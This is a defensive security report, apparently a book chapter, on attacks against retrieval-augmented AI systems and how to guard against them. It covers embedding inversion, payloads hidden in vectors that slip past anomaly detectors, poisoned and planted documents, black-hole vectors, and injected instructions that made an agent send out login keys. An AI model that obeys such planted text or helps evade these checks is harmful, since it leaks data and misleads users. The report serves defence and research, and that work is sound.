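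Earlier attacks had recovered 50–70% of the words in a sentence, according to *Inverting Multi-Vector Visual Document Indices* (2026). Morris and colleagues recovered 92% of 32-token Wikipedia passages exactly from embeddings made with GTR-base, an open model. The attack's first guess was almost never exact, and most of the improvement came from the embedding model's feedback. In a simpler version of the attack, 50 rounds of correction recovered 52.0% of passages with this feedback and 4.2% without it. Reaching 92% also required keeping several candidate texts in each round instead of one.

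### Results for current embedding models

Elaasar and Lopes tested the same attack on GTR-base and two commercial embedding models, one from OpenAI and one from Mistral. They used 800 texts of each type, each 60 to 80 characters long. The table shows the share of texts recovered exactly, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces.

| Type of text | OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | Mistral mistral-embed | GTR-base |
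|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related requests | 47.4% | 31.6% | 14.8% |
| General requests | 24.5% | 18.5% | 11.1% |
| Wikipedia passages | 14.4% | 9.9% | 9.0% |
| Short pieces of code | 9.8% | 7.0% | 6.0% |

The health-related texts were requests that people had typed to a chatbot, not clinical notes. Many may have begun with stock phrases such as "What are the symptoms of", which are easy to guess. Elaasar and Lopes didn't test how well the attack works without the embedding, so some of its success may come from guessing common phrases.

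But they allowed only five rounds of correction and kept one candidate text at a time. When Morris and colleagues kept several candidates for an older OpenAI model, exact recovery rose from 14.8% to 60.9%. An attacker who ran more rounds and kept more candidates would therefore probably do better than the table suggests.

Training the attack on OpenAI's model took about 62 hours on five graphics processors. This is a modest obstacle, because an attacker needs to train it only once per embedding model and can then use it on any company's store that uses that model.

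### Long texts

Exact recovery becomes much harder as texts get longer. With the older OpenAI model, the rate of exact recovery fell from 60.9% for texts of about 32 tokens to 8.0% for texts of about 81. An embedding has the same number of entries however long the text is, so those entries have to encode more details when the text is longer.

The attack still recovered many of the words. Its score for recovering the right words in any order fell only from 96 to 84 out of 100. On unfamiliar collections with texts of about 128 tokens, it scored between 51 and 65. Its first guess alone scored 34 to 40 on these, so perhaps half of the final score reflects common words and the general subject.

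Morris and colleagues tested texts of at most 128 tokens, a quarter of the 512-token chunk size that Microsoft recommends. A more recent study of defences, *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, September 2026), cut texts to 32 tokens before attacking them because the attack model couldn't handle other lengths. These experiments neither show that an attacker can read a 512-token chunk word for word nor rule out that a future attack will.

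At Tarn Scales, the five chunks of the parental leave page are therefore fairly well protected from exact recovery. The shortest entries are the most exposed. These might include email subject lines, customer database fields and the one-sentence notes that an agent saves to memory, which often contain the most sensitive facts.

### Attackers without the embedding model

Vec2text needs the embedding model twice, first to produce training pairs and then to check each guess. Most attackers can easily get this access, since many companies rent the same few models. Morris and colleagues calculated that embedding five million texts of 70 tokens cost $35 at 2023 prices. The number of entries in a stolen embedding also helps identify the model, because OpenAI's smaller model produces 1,536 and Mistral's produces 1,024.

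Newer attacks need less preparation. *ALGEN* (2025) criticises earlier methods for needing between 100,000 and five million training examples. Its attacker trains a text generator on public data using their own embedding model. They then need only a few samples to work out a linear transformation, a fixed table of multiplications and additions, that converts the victim's embeddings into the attacker's.

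*Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025) presents a single method for recovering text from any model's embeddings. On emails from the energy company Enron, it reports a leakage rate above 80% for sensitive information across all the models it tested. An attacker can recover this information without getting every word of an email right.

Zero2Text, a 2026 attack, needs no training or stolen texts, but it must query the embedding model. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) compares these methods and finds that each requires access to the model or leaked pairs of texts and embeddings. A company can therefore make inversion considerably harder by running a private embedding model that outsiders can't query.

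Leaked pairs may be easier to find than they sound. The Tarn Scales index probably contains product manuals that the company also publishes on its website. If the metadata in a stolen backup includes file paths, the thief can match each manual to its embeddings to get a starting set of pairs.

### Exact text, names or topic

How much the thief needs to recover depends on the document. The topic is the easiest to find and requires no inversion. The thief can embed the words "medical leave" with the same model and search the stolen store for the nearest entries, as the assistant does.

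Revealing a medical note's topic and the patient's name does nearly all the harm that revealing the whole note would. Morris and colleagues tested the attack on hospital notes cut to 32 tokens. Other researchers had already replaced the patients' names with invented ones. The attack recovered only 26% of the notes exactly, but 89% of the full names. It did worse on specialised medical terms and multi-word events. In one note, it got the surname slightly wrong but correctly recovered the fact that an infant was still on a breathing tube.

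Elaasar and Lopes didn't measure how often they recovered names, so there is no comparable figure for the newer models. But a thief may not need to extract the name from the embedding. If the file path of the Tarn Scales note contains the employee's name, the thief only has to recover the topic from the embedding and link the two, which is the data-association problem again.

A contract is different because its value to a competitor often lies in the figures. The names and topic may reveal that Tarn Scales is negotiating with a particular hospital group, which can be damaging before a deal is public. Once the relationship is known, the competitor wants the discount, the delivery date or the limit on liability, and an approximate answer is of little use. In the glass artist example, a guess with a similarity of 0.99 still had the wrong day and town.

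One weakness of contracts is that much of their wording is standard. Suppose a former customer has the Tarn Scales template and knows everything in a chunk except the discount. The customer can write out the chunk with each whole percentage from 0 to 100, embed all 101 versions and see which one matches the stolen embedding. This works even for a long chunk, if the rest of the wording is exactly right.

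### Added noise

The simplest defence is to add a small random amount to every entry of an embedding before storing it. Morris and colleagues used the formula

φ_noisy(*x*) = φ(*x*) + λε

where ε is random noise with a standard deviation of 1 and λ sets its strength. For GTR-base, whose embeddings have 768 entries and a length of 1, the noise has a length of about λ × √768. With λ = 0.01, that is 0.28, and the noisy embedding still has a similarity of about 0.96 with the original. With λ = 0.1, the noise is nearly three times as long as the embedding itself and the similarity drops to about 0.34.

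At the lower noise setting, search quality fell by about 2%, while the attack's score for matching runs of words fell to 13% of its original level. At the higher setting, search hardly worked at all. A company can therefore add a little noise with little effect on search, but it can't add much more.

An attacker may still learn something from recovered text that scores low for matching runs of words. Feng and colleagues measured how many individual words the recovered and original texts shared, on a scale from 0 to 1. Averaged over their ten collections, the score was 0.91 without a defence and 0.40 with noise at the same setting. Morris and colleagues say that someone might still infer the area of medicine or the treatment from a noisy embedding.

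They also trained their attack on clean embeddings. They acknowledge that an attacker who knows about the noise might recover more by training on noisy ones.

### Secret transformations and encryption

A company could instead alter its embeddings in a way that only it knows how to reverse. One proposal multiplies every embedding by the same secret number. Feng and colleagues point out that an attacker can undo this by normalising the embeddings, a routine step that divides each one by its length. Multiplying the earlier example (2, 3, 6) by 5 gives (10, 15, 30), but dividing either embedding by its length gives (2/7, 3/7, 6/7).

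A secret rotation is better because it changes the direction of every embedding. If the company applies the same rotation to its questions, the similarities stay the same, so search quality doesn't suffer. But a rotation is a linear transformation, which is what ALGEN learns to undo from a few samples. A thief who can match some published manuals to their rotated embeddings could probably approximate the rotation well, so it is most useful against a thief who can't match any texts to their embeddings.

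Encryption relies on keeping the key secret, not the method. Ordinary encryption protects a stolen disk or backup well, but the store has to decrypt the embeddings to search them, so anyone who breaks into the running system can read them. Mu and colleagues list retrieval with homomorphic encryption, which lets a server calculate with encrypted numbers, among the available defences. The hosting service could compute the similarity scores without seeing the embeddings, the question or the scores, and the company would decrypt the scores itself.

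Such a search should return nearly the same results as an ordinary one. Its main drawback is speed, because multiplying encrypted numbers takes far more computation, so it may suit a few thousand personnel files better than a company's whole mail archive. It also does not protect against an employee or agent that is allowed to decrypt the results.

### Shadow queries

SHAQ, a system from Feng and colleagues, stores embeddings of likely search queries instead of the document's own embedding. A language model writes ten questions or short phrases that somebody might use to look for each document. SHAQ embeds these "shadow queries", shuffles them among those of other documents and keeps a separate list that links each one to its document. When an employee's question resembles a shadow query, the software looks up the document on that list.

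An attacker who inverts a stored embedding gets a shadow query, not the document. The average word-overlap score fell to 0.27, compared with 0.40 for added noise. Search quality, measured by how high relevant documents rank, fell by about 4% on average. It improved on some collections but fell noticeably on others, including one of arguments and counterarguments.

The researchers then tested an attacker who knew exactly how the method worked. This attacker found the nine embeddings closest to a stolen one, inverted all ten and asked the same language model to piece the document together. The score rose to 0.34, still well below the 0.91 for unprotected embeddings. The attacker did not have the list that links queries to documents, so a company has to store that list separately from the embeddings.

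These scores may overstate how well SHAQ protects a particular secret. By the same measure, the shadow queries' word overlap with the documents was about 0.28, so an attack score of 0.27 suggests that the attacker recovered most of what the queries contained. SHAQ works because the queries leave things out, but nothing ensures that they leave out the sensitive part. For the medical note at Tarn Scales, a useful shadow query might well contain the employee's name and the words "early leave". It would also be short, and so easier to invert than the original chunk.

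Feng and colleagues did not measure the recovery of names. A company could ask the language model to keep names and figures out of the shadow queries, but employees would then have trouble finding documents by customer name. SHAQ also multiplies the number of embeddings by ten and requires a language model to process every new or changed document.

| Defence | Measured protection | Loss of search quality | Against an attacker who knows the defence |
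|---|---|---|---|
| Added noise (λ = 0.01) | Word overlap falls from 0.91 to 0.40 | 1–2% | Probably weaker, but these studies did not test it |
| Secret scaling | None after normalisation | None | Fails |
| Secret rotation | Not measured in these studies | None | Likely to fail if the attacker has some known texts |
| Homomorphic encryption | Not measured in these studies | Little, but searches are slower | Holds while the key is secret |
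| SHAQ | Word overlap falls from 0.91 to 0.27 | About 4% | Weaker, with word overlap of 0.34 |

A vector store still needs guarding even with these defences in place. Morris and colleagues recommend protecting embeddings in the same way as the text they came from, and Elaasar and Lopes recommend the same access controls and retention periods for both. For most companies, these protections are more urgent than choosing between noise and shadow queries, particularly if the store also holds the text of each chunk.

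### Embeddings that carry hidden data

Besides the content it is meant to represent, which inversion can recover, an embedding can carry hidden data. An insider who can write to the ingestion pipeline can alter vectors to hide a payload in them while searches still appear to work. *VectorSmuggle* (Wanger, 2026) studies this risk and how to detect it.

Wanger's insider is an engineer who can add documents and read backups of the vector store, but can't take confidential files out because DLP software checks them. DLP software doesn't inspect the numbers in an embedding, so a backup that leaves the company by a normal route could contain the confidential material without setting off an alarm. An engineer who can already copy the text of every chunk doesn't need this method, so the risk mainly concerns secrets that the store doesn't hold in readable form.

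For the method with the clearest limit, the most that one vector can hold is

*C* = ⌊*d*/2⌋ × *b* bits

where *d* is the number of dimensions (entries), ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down, and *b* is the number of bits for each pair of dimensions. With 3,072 dimensions and one bit per pair, this gives 1,536 bits, or 192 bytes. The 500 customer records from Tarn Scales, at 20,000 bytes, would fit in 105 vectors.

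With ten bits per pair, a vector can hold at most 1,920 bytes, but a vector filled that far no longer resembles the original, and ordinary searches would miss it. Wanger estimates that storing about 290 bytes would leave search usable. The recipient needs the original vectors to read the payload, so the method works only for records that the insider added or has copies of.

### What detectors caught and missed

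Wanger trained two standard anomaly detectors on clean embeddings, then tested them on a mixture of clean and altered ones. Wanger measured their performance by AUC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen altered vector as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1.

The detectors easily found crude alterations. Whenever an alteration clearly changed the direction of the vectors, at least one detector scored 0.85 or more, and some scored 1.00. But the detectors did no better than guessing on a subtler kind that preserves the statistics they rely on. This was true for five embedding models and for collections of up to 16,763 chunks.

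The subtle alteration becomes easier to detect as it carries more data. On real embeddings with 3,072 dimensions, the better detector scored about 0.6 for 64 hidden bytes per vector, around 0.9 for 256 and 1.00 for 512. In a second test, it scored between 0.83 and 0.92 for 64 bytes. Wanger attributes the higher scores to the larger set of clean examples, 6,705 instead of 27. But the vectors in that test also had fewer dimensions (768), so the same payload disturbed them more.

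A detector with a high AUC can still miss most altered vectors and raise many false alarms. For one alteration, the detector had an AUC of 0.86 but caught 39% of altered vectors when set to flag 1% of clean ones. In a store with a million vectors, that setting would produce about 10,000 false alarms.

The detectors also did badly against an attacker who knew exactly how they worked and made altered vectors look more normal than clean ones while barely changing their direction. Wanger did not show that these vectors could also carry a payload, so the test proves only that the detectors are easy to fool. The detectors are a reasonable first check for careless tampering.

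A company is unlikely to have even that check unless it builds one. Wanger reviewed the documentation of seven systems: Qdrant, Pinecone, Weaviate, Milvus, Chroma, pgvector and FAISS. Most offered logins and encrypted connections. None had a built-in feature for checking whether a vector has changed, spotting unusual vectors when they are added, or proving where a vector came from.

Some stores unintentionally weaken hidden payloads when they compress vectors to save space. A method called product quantization replaces each vector with an approximation, which damages the payload along with other fine detail. In Wanger's tests, the compressed vectors had a similarity of 0.76 to 0.88 with the originals. Qdrant's lighter compression did not help, because the store kept the full vector and returned it on request.

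### Signing each vector

Wanger's proposed defence, VectorPin, attaches a signed record to every embedding. It uses a hash, a short fingerprint of some data that changes if anything in the data changes, and a digital signature, which only the holder of a private key can create but anyone with the matching public key can check. The process has five steps:

1. The embedding service turns a chunk into a vector and immediately computes one hash of the text and another of the vector.
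2. It writes both hashes into a small record, with the name of the embedding model, the format of the vector and the time.
3. It signs the record with its private key and stores the record beside the vector.
4. When software later retrieves the vector, it checks the signature with the public key, computes the vector's hash again and compares it with the signed one. It can also check the text and the model name.
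5. If something doesn't match, the software keeps the chunk away from the language model, alerts the security team and waits for the pipeline to process the source document again.

A signed vector fails this check if it has changed at all, so VectorPin catches the subtle alteration that the detectors missed. It also catches accidental changes. If a store returns only compressed approximations, every vector would fail the check, even those nobody had tampered with, so the company would need to keep exact copies.

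The timing of the check also matters, because a thief who takes a backup has no reason to run the check, and a payload could leave before anybody retrieves the altered vector. Wanger suggests checking the whole store every hour or every night. To stop this kind of leak, a company would also have to check each backup before it leaves and reject any vector without a signature.

VectorPin can't help if somebody steals the private key, because the thief can then sign anything. It also can't detect a bad vector that the pipeline signed at ingestion, which is a problem because the insider in Wanger's scenario can write to the pipeline. At Tarn Scales, VectorPin would detect changes that the contractor who maintains the wiki connector made to vectors after the embedding service had signed them, but an engineer who runs that service could alter vectors before they were signed. The company therefore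 has to keep the signing service and its key out of reach of the people who maintain the rest of the pipeline.

Someone can also copy a valid record, with its vector and text, to another place in the store unless the company includes an entry number in the signed part. The signature does not prevent inversion, because it leaves the vector readable.

Wanger works at ThirdKey, which publishes VectorPin and related open-source security tools, and hopes a large database vendor will adopt VectorPin. Its signature and hash methods are well established, but an independent trial at an operating company would show how often legitimate changes trigger the alarm.

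VectorPin also does not check whether the source document is accurate. If someone adds false text to a wiki page before the pipeline collects it, the embedding service will produce a correct embedding of that text and sign it, and every later check will succeed.

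## Poisoned and planted content in the index

Suppose someone edits the payroll page on the Tarn Scales wiki so that it gives the wrong email address for the company's outside accountant. An employee asks the assistant where to send this month's salary file, gets that address and emails the file to a stranger. The page contains no instructions for the assistant, and the assistant accurately reported what it found.

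People call this poisoning, but they use the same word for two other attacks that need different controls:

| What the attacker plants | What it changes | Example at Tarn Scales | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A false fact | The answer | A wrong address for the accountant | Anyone who can edit or submit a page |
| An instruction | The agent's actions | A support ticket that tells the assistant to put customer records in a link | Anyone who can file a ticket |
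| An altered vector or embedding model | What the search finds | Entries that come up for nearly every question | Someone who can write to the vector store, or who supplies the embeddings or the model |

A filter that looks for commands might catch the ticket, but it will not catch the false address, which contains no command. Neither the filter nor a reader would notice an altered vector, because the text stored with it can be ordinary.

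### Being retrieved and being believed

Much of the research on planted text builds on Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, who set out two conditions that a planted passage must meet. For a question *Q* and a wrong answer *R* that the attacker wants:

- **Retrieval condition:** the passage must be among the *k* passages most similar to *Q*.
- **Generation condition:** the model must answer *R* when it reads *Q* with that passage as its only context.

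A planted passage must rank high enough to be retrieved and must also change the model's answer, and these requirements can conflict. A passage that only repeats the question ranks high but doesn't change the answer, while a persuasive false statement may rank too low to be retrieved. Zou and colleagues therefore built each passage from two pieces of text, one to get it retrieved and one to change the answer. They planted five such passages per question in a collection of 2.7 million texts, and the software retrieved five passages per question.

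| Planted text | Share of retrieved passages that were planted | Wrong answers obtained |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 100% | 3% |
| Meaningless text tuned to rank high | 99% | 1% |
| The false statement alone | 48% | 69% |
| Both parts together | 96% | 97% |

These tests used Google's PaLM 2. On two larger collections, the combined passages succeeded for 99% and 91% of questions. The size of the collection gave little protection because the model receives only the few passages nearest to the question, and nearly all of those came from the attacker. In the third row, an ordinary false statement with no tuning worked for more than two-thirds of questions, so an honest mistake on a wiki page could have the same effect.

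### One planted document

Few attackers can plant five documents for every question. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limited the attacker to one per question. *DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) compared five single-document attacks, each with a different style of persuasion, on eight models. The table shows how often the false answer appeared, averaged over three sets of 100 questions.

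| Model | Plain assertion | Invented experts | Direct instruction | "Recent update" | Denial of the true answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 34% | 52% | 45% | 46% | 52% |
| GPT-5.2 | 54% | 63% | 94% | 84% | 69% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41% | 38% | 55% | 79% | 40% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 43% | 44% | 37% | 52% | 52% |

Newer models were not consistently harder to mislead. GPT-5.2 did worse than the much older GPT-4o against all five attacks. GPT-5.5 resisted most of them better than GPT-5.2 but still did badly when the passage presented the false answer as a recent update. That weakness is hard to train away because companies use retrieval so that the model will accept newer information than it learned in training.

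These rates are probably too high in one respect, because Zhurekbay and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the false answer appeared anywhere in the response, even in a sentence that rejected it. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) found that with one planted passage, 60 of 100 responses from a small Llama model contained the false answer. A second model classified only 35 as endorsing it and another nine as unclear.

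In another respect, the rates may underestimate the risk to a company. The questions concern public facts, such as the number of episodes in a television series, and Zhurekbay and colleagues kept only those that the system answered correctly without an attack. A model may have learned such facts in training and be less likely to accept a passage that contradicts them. It did not learn the Tarn Scales accountant's address in training, so it has no learned answer that conflicts with the false one.

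False advice can be as harmful as a false fact. In *Semantic Chameleon*, Thornton (2026) planted unsafe technical advice, such as how to switch off a login check during an emergency. GPT-5.3 passed on the advice in 7 of 15 scenarios and Llama 4 in 14. Fifteen scenarios are too few to estimate a precise rate, but the gap between the two models is large.

### Instructions that wait for the right question

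EchoLeak showed that attackers can steal data with a planted email once Copilot retrieves it. Many experiments skip retrieval and put the malicious text directly in the model's context. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a search would find such text in 11 realistic collections. With ordinary questions and no special preparation, the search never found it. An instruction to send out login keys doesn't resemble a question about payroll the way a false statement about payroll does.

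The researchers then used an automated method to add a short piece of text that raised the passage's rank. With this text added, searches found the passage almost every time with all eight embedding models they tried, and the attack cost as little as $0.21 per target question. In one test, a user asked an agent to summarise emails on a common topic, and a single planted email got GPT-4o to send out the user's login keys in about 80% of trials. The method needs repeated access to the embedding model, so keeping the model private should make this attack harder. It also hinders embedding inversion.

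*A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) points out that one document containing a planted instruction, submitted through a normal channel such as a product review, reaches every user whose question retrieves it. Park's research for the security company Trend Micro, *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part IV*, describes the same risk from feedback forms and comments.

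Agents are more exposed than simple question-answering systems because, as *SoK* (2026) observes, each search is another chance to retrieve planted text. If one search in fifty returned a planted passage, an agent that ran 20 independent searches per task would retrieve at least one in about 33% of tasks (1 − 0.98²⁰).

### Vectors at the centre of the collection

An attacker who can write vectors directly doesn't need to predict users' questions. *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a "black-hole attack", which places vectors near the centre of a collection, where they become close neighbours of many questions.

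The reason is geometric. Suppose each vector has *d* entries that vary independently around an average, with variance σ². The centre of the collection is the list of those averages. Then:

- The squared distance from a vector to the centre is *d*σ² on average.
- The squared distance between two vectors is 2*d*σ² on average, because both of them vary.

The centre is therefore only √½ ≈ 0.71 times as far away as a typical other vector. This hardly matters with few dimensions, since most vectors have some neighbours that are much closer than average, but distances become nearly equal as the number of dimensions grows. If the entries follow a normal distribution, the squared distance between two vectors typically varies by a fraction √(2/*d*) of its average, which is 45% for 10 dimensions but only 4.5% for 1,000. Another vector is closer than the centre only if its squared distance is less than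 about half the average, which is common with 10 dimensions and practically impossible with 1,000.

Hardly any genuine vectors lie near the centre, so a vector planted there has little competition. Real embeddings also form clusters by topic, which makes planting at a single centre less effective. When Li and colleagues added 1% malicious vectors at the overall centre, these took about 30% of the top-ten results. Dividing the collection into more than 3,000 clusters and planting vectors at the centre of each worked much better. The ranges below cover three embedding models with an exact search.

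| Collection | Share of top-ten results taken | Questions with at least one planted result |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 68–77% | 90–94% |
| Natural Questions | 47–58% | 70–80% |
| MS MARCO | 30–55% | 46–72% |

The planted results also lowered the accuracy score of the final answers, from 51.8 to 37.0 out of 100 in a question-answering system built on HotpotQA.

Planting vectors equal to 1% of a collection, which Li and colleagues describe as a small number, would add 50,000 entries to a collection of 5 million. A company that watches the size of its index could well notice them. The attacker also needs unusual access, because the vectors have to be added directly. Someone who files a support ticket can't do this, since they supply only text and the pipeline computes the vector. The contractor who maintains the wiki connector might be able to, and so could someone who publishes a dataset with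 embeddings included. In three such public datasets, planted vectors made up 71% to 76% of the top-ten results.

The simplest protection is therefore for a company to compute every embedding itself from the text. Signed embeddings would also expose vectors that did not come from the embedding service. Li and colleagues tested other defences, which look only at the geometry:

| Defence | Planted share of top-ten results | Correct results still found |
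|---|---|---|
| None | 53–77% | n/a |
| Rescaling each vector's entries | 65–83% | 86–90% |
| Subtracting the centre from every vector | 2–12% | 59–77% |
| noHub, which rearranges the vectors to spread out neighbours | 1–47% | 5–11% |
| Removing vectors that are neighbours of unusually many others | 2–7% | 95–96% |

Rescaling made the attack worse. Subtracting the centre worked well against it but lost about a quarter to two-fifths of the correct results, which few companies would accept. The last defence takes a sample of stored vectors, counts how often each entry appears among their nearest neighbours, and deletes entries that appear more than twice as often as the median. The searches take only seconds with an approximate index.

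That defence did much less against attackers who had never seen the collection. These attackers embedded questions from public datasets and planted vectors at the centres of the resulting embeddings. Questions resemble one another more than they resemble documents, so the planted vectors were close to new questions. On HotpotQA, they took 93.4% of the top-ten results before the defence and 91.9% after it. The defence missed them because its sample came from stored documents. A company could try sampling from its employees' past questions instead, but Li and colleagues did not test this.

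Attackers can also train a backdoor into the embedding model so that it produces a chosen vector whenever a text contains a secret word or pattern. A document with that pattern then appears in searches where it doesn't belong. The model otherwise seems normal, so ordinary tests are unlikely to find the pattern. Computing embeddings in-house does not help if the model is backdoored. A company should get its model from a supplier it trusts and check the file's hash against the published one.

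### Controls in the ingestion pipeline

In May 2025, security agencies from the US, Australia, New Zealand and the UK published joint guidance on protecting AI data. That guidance is NSA, CISA and FBI's *AI Data Security* (2025), which deals mainly with training data, though most of its advice also applies to retrieval indexes. CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, recommends it to defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure in *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025).

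The agencies suggest adding enough good data to outnumber the poisoned examples, but they note that this works only during training. In retrieval, five poisoned passages among millions were enough for an attack to succeed, so Tarn Scales has to keep bad documents out of the index, or at least know where each one came from.

The first control limits who can write to each source. Only payroll staff need to edit the payroll page. Strangers have to be able to submit support tickets, but the company can put the tickets in a separate index that the assistant searches only for support questions. A planted ticket then can't affect the answer to a question about salaries, but the assistant will also miss relevant tickets when someone asks a broader question.

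**Source verification.** A source can change hands, as the expired domain in ForcedLeak did. The agencies describe "split-view poisoning", in which someone buys an expired domain that a dataset still links to and replaces the content there. Gaining control of enough material to poison a large public dataset can cost between $60 and $1,000. The remedy is to record a hash of each file at review and reject any later download whose hash doesn't match. This works better for a supplier's manual than for a news page, which is expected to change.

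In "frontrunning poisoning", an attacker edits a public site just before a scheduled copy, leaving little time for anyone to correct the edit first. Researchers estimated that an attacker could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. The nightly refresh at Tarn Scales has the same weakness. If somebody changes the accountant's address shortly before the refresh and restores it soon afterwards, the wiki will look correct all the next day while the assistant gives the wrong answer. The pipeline could index only revisions that a second person has approved or that have stood unchanged for a day.

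The agencies also recommend that whoever revises a dataset sign the revision. If a change to a wiki page is signed, the company knows whom to ask about the new address, though the signature can't show that the address is right.

**Removing hidden text.** Web pages and documents can contain text that software reads but people don't see. In *Hidden-in-Plain-Text*, Guo and Wei (2026) built 6,200 test pages styled like social media, with instructions in five kinds of hidden or easily overlooked text. They measured how often four open models followed those instructions.

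| Where the instruction was | No defence | Hidden text removed | Characters standardised | All defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden parts of the page | 34.0% | 12.3% | 33.1% | 5.0% |
| Image descriptions | 27.8% | 11.1% | 27.0% | 4.8% |
| Invisible characters | 23.2% | 23.0% | 7.8% | 4.2% |
| Average of all five kinds | 24.9% | 13.1% | 21.3% | 4.7% |

The last column also includes a rule that every sentence in an answer must cite a retrieved passage. Removing hidden text added about 31 milliseconds to a median response time of one second, and standardising characters added 5 milliseconds. Together, they reduced the share of questions the system could answer by about two percentage points. With all defences in place, attackers who adapted their wording raised their success rate on real web pages from 4.3% to 5.4%.

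Cleaning a page removes only hidden content, but nearly half of the attacks that got past the defences used plain commands in the visible text.

**Scanning for instructions.** A classifier can look for those commands. AgentRedGuard, the filter that Dingeto and Leeney trained for tool results, could run once on each document at ingestion. It raised no false alarms on 110 harmless results, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3/110, or 2.7%. At that rate, an index of 50,000 chunks would produce nearly 1,400 false alarms. The rate might be higher at Tarn Scales, because repair guides consist largely of commands.

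The agencies advise against storing suspicious data. A pipeline can quarantine flagged documents outside the index until a person has checked them, but a reviewer with 1,400 repair guides to read will soon approve them without reading them. Sorting the queue by possible harm would be better. A new bank account, email address or access rule is worth checking even if no filter flags it, because filters can't detect false facts. Since review takes time, the assistant will sometimes lack the latest changes.

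**Versioning and rollback.** Some bad documents will still get in. The agencies recommend a signed, append-only record, in which each change becomes a new entry and nobody can rewrite an old one undetected. If the payroll team finds on Thursday that the address has been wrong since Monday, it can restore Sunday's version. It also has to replace the page's chunks and embeddings, clear any cached answers and delete summaries that agents saved to memory. A log of which answers used the page would show who needs a warning. The agencies acknowledge that a company may have to delete old material, so an append-only record needs rules for personal data.

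**Trust labels.** The pipeline should label every chunk with its source, its last editor, whether an outsider could have written it and whether anyone has reviewed it. Like access lists, these labels have to survive chunking. They protect the agent only if other software checks them as the text moves through it.

### Checks at search and answer time

If a planted document reaches the index, the search can still rank it too low for the model to read. Many systems use hybrid search, which combines the similarity of embeddings with a score for matching keywords. Thornton used the formula

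score = α × *v* + (1 − α) × *b*

where *v* is the vector score, *b* is the keyword score and both run from 0 to 1. Suppose α is 0.5, and a planted text tuned to the embedding model scores 0.95 on vectors but 0.1 on keywords. Its total is 0.525. A genuine page with 0.8 and 0.7 gets 0.75 and ranks above it.

In a collection of 67,941 posts about computer security, Thornton tested 50 attacks that each needed two planted documents in the top five results. Vector search returned both documents in 19 cases, and hybrid search in none. Attackers who tuned their documents for both the keyword and vector scores used in hybrid search succeeded in 20% to 44% of cases, but Thornton ran that test on a sample of only 2,000 documents, where planted text has less competition. In a sample of 2,000 Wikipedia articles, hybrid search returned both planted documents in the top five in all 25 trials at every setting.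 They also appeared for most harmless questions, which would make them easier to notice.

Other defences work on the passages after retrieval. Zhurekbay and colleagues tested five of them against their single-document attacks. The table shows results for the "recent update" attack, again averaged over the three question sets.

| Defence | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek-V4-flash |
|---|---|---|---|
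| None | 84% | 77% | 52% |
| Reword the question before searching | 82% | 74% | 49% |
| Tell the model to be sceptical | 24% | 29% | 14% |
| Filter out passages that look inconsistent | 72% | 61% | 36% |
| Answer from separate groups of passages, then vote | 22% | 18% | 11% |
| Have the model compare passages with its own knowledge | 6% | 65% | 49% |

Rewording the question barely helped, so the attacks don't depend on its exact wording. Checking against the model's own knowledge worked very well for GPT-5.2 but poorly for the other two models. This check would probably help little with the accountant's address, which no model has learned.

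The effect of warning a model about unreliable evidence also depends on the model. When Dahal and Xiong added such a warning to the small Llama model's prompt, the share of answers that endorsed the false claim rose from 35% to 61% on one question set and from 42% to 55% on another. A company should test such a warning on its own model before relying on it.

Voting gave the most consistent reduction in these tests. The software splits the passages into groups, gets a separate answer from each group and combines the results, so one planted passage can influence only one vote. If five passages all help answer the question and each forms its own group, an attacker needs three of them to win a majority. But a company often has only one page on a subject. If the other passages don't mention the accountant, the vote is between one genuine address and one false one. Voting also requires several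 model calls and works badly when an answer depends on combining passages.

A defence can introduce errors as well as prevent them. Dahal and Xiong measure the net effect as

*N* = *P* − *J*

where *P* is the share of questions for which the defence removes the false answer and *J* is the share for which it introduces it. In one test of TrustRAG, the inconsistency filter from the table, both were 20%, so it appeared to achieve nothing. When people read those 40 answers, they confirmed 16 of the preventions but only 6 of the introductions. In the other 14, the defended answer mentioned the false claim in order to question or reject it. A buyer who sees only an attack success rate can't tell whether a defence failed or the scoring did.

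A detector's success can also depend on the number of planted passages. Dahal and Xiong tested a detector for unusual retrieval scores. It stopped 59 of 60 answers containing the false claim when there was one planted passage among five, but none when there were five planted passages.

Checking whether sources agree fails for a similar reason if one person wrote them all. The agencies recommend checking web data for consensus, such as trusting an image caption only if it appears on many sites, so that an attacker would have to poison many sites. *Micro-Collaborative Poisoning* (2026) describes an attack that spreads a single false claim over five short, neutral-sounding documents, each with a different role in the argument. Software that counts documents would find five that seem to agree. It should count independent authors or owners instead, which requires the pipeline to keep that information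 with each chunk.

A few facts should come from a controlled source rather than from search. Tarn Scales could keep payment details and outside contacts in a small database where two people must approve any change, and have the assistant look them up there instead of in the wiki. An attacker could still plant a false address on the payroll page, but the assistant would not use it in its answer.

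## Tracking sensitive data through the whole agent

Most agents stop checking a chunk's access list and trust labels once the chunk enters the model's context, where it mixes with everything else the agent has read. Information-flow control keeps tracking this information after that point. Software outside the model labels each piece of data with who may read it and whether an outsider could have written it, applies those labels to anything the agent makes from the data, and checks them before every tool call.

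### Two rules

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, base their checks on two rules:

- **Secrecy:** A tool call may send data only to recipients who are allowed to read all of it.
- **Integrity:** An action with consequences, such as a payment or a change to a record, may go ahead only if no untrusted data influenced it.

The secrecy rule limits the damage planted instructions can do, but it doesn't stop an agent from following them. A deceived agent might still send a colleague an odd message, but it couldn't send the discount list to a stranger.

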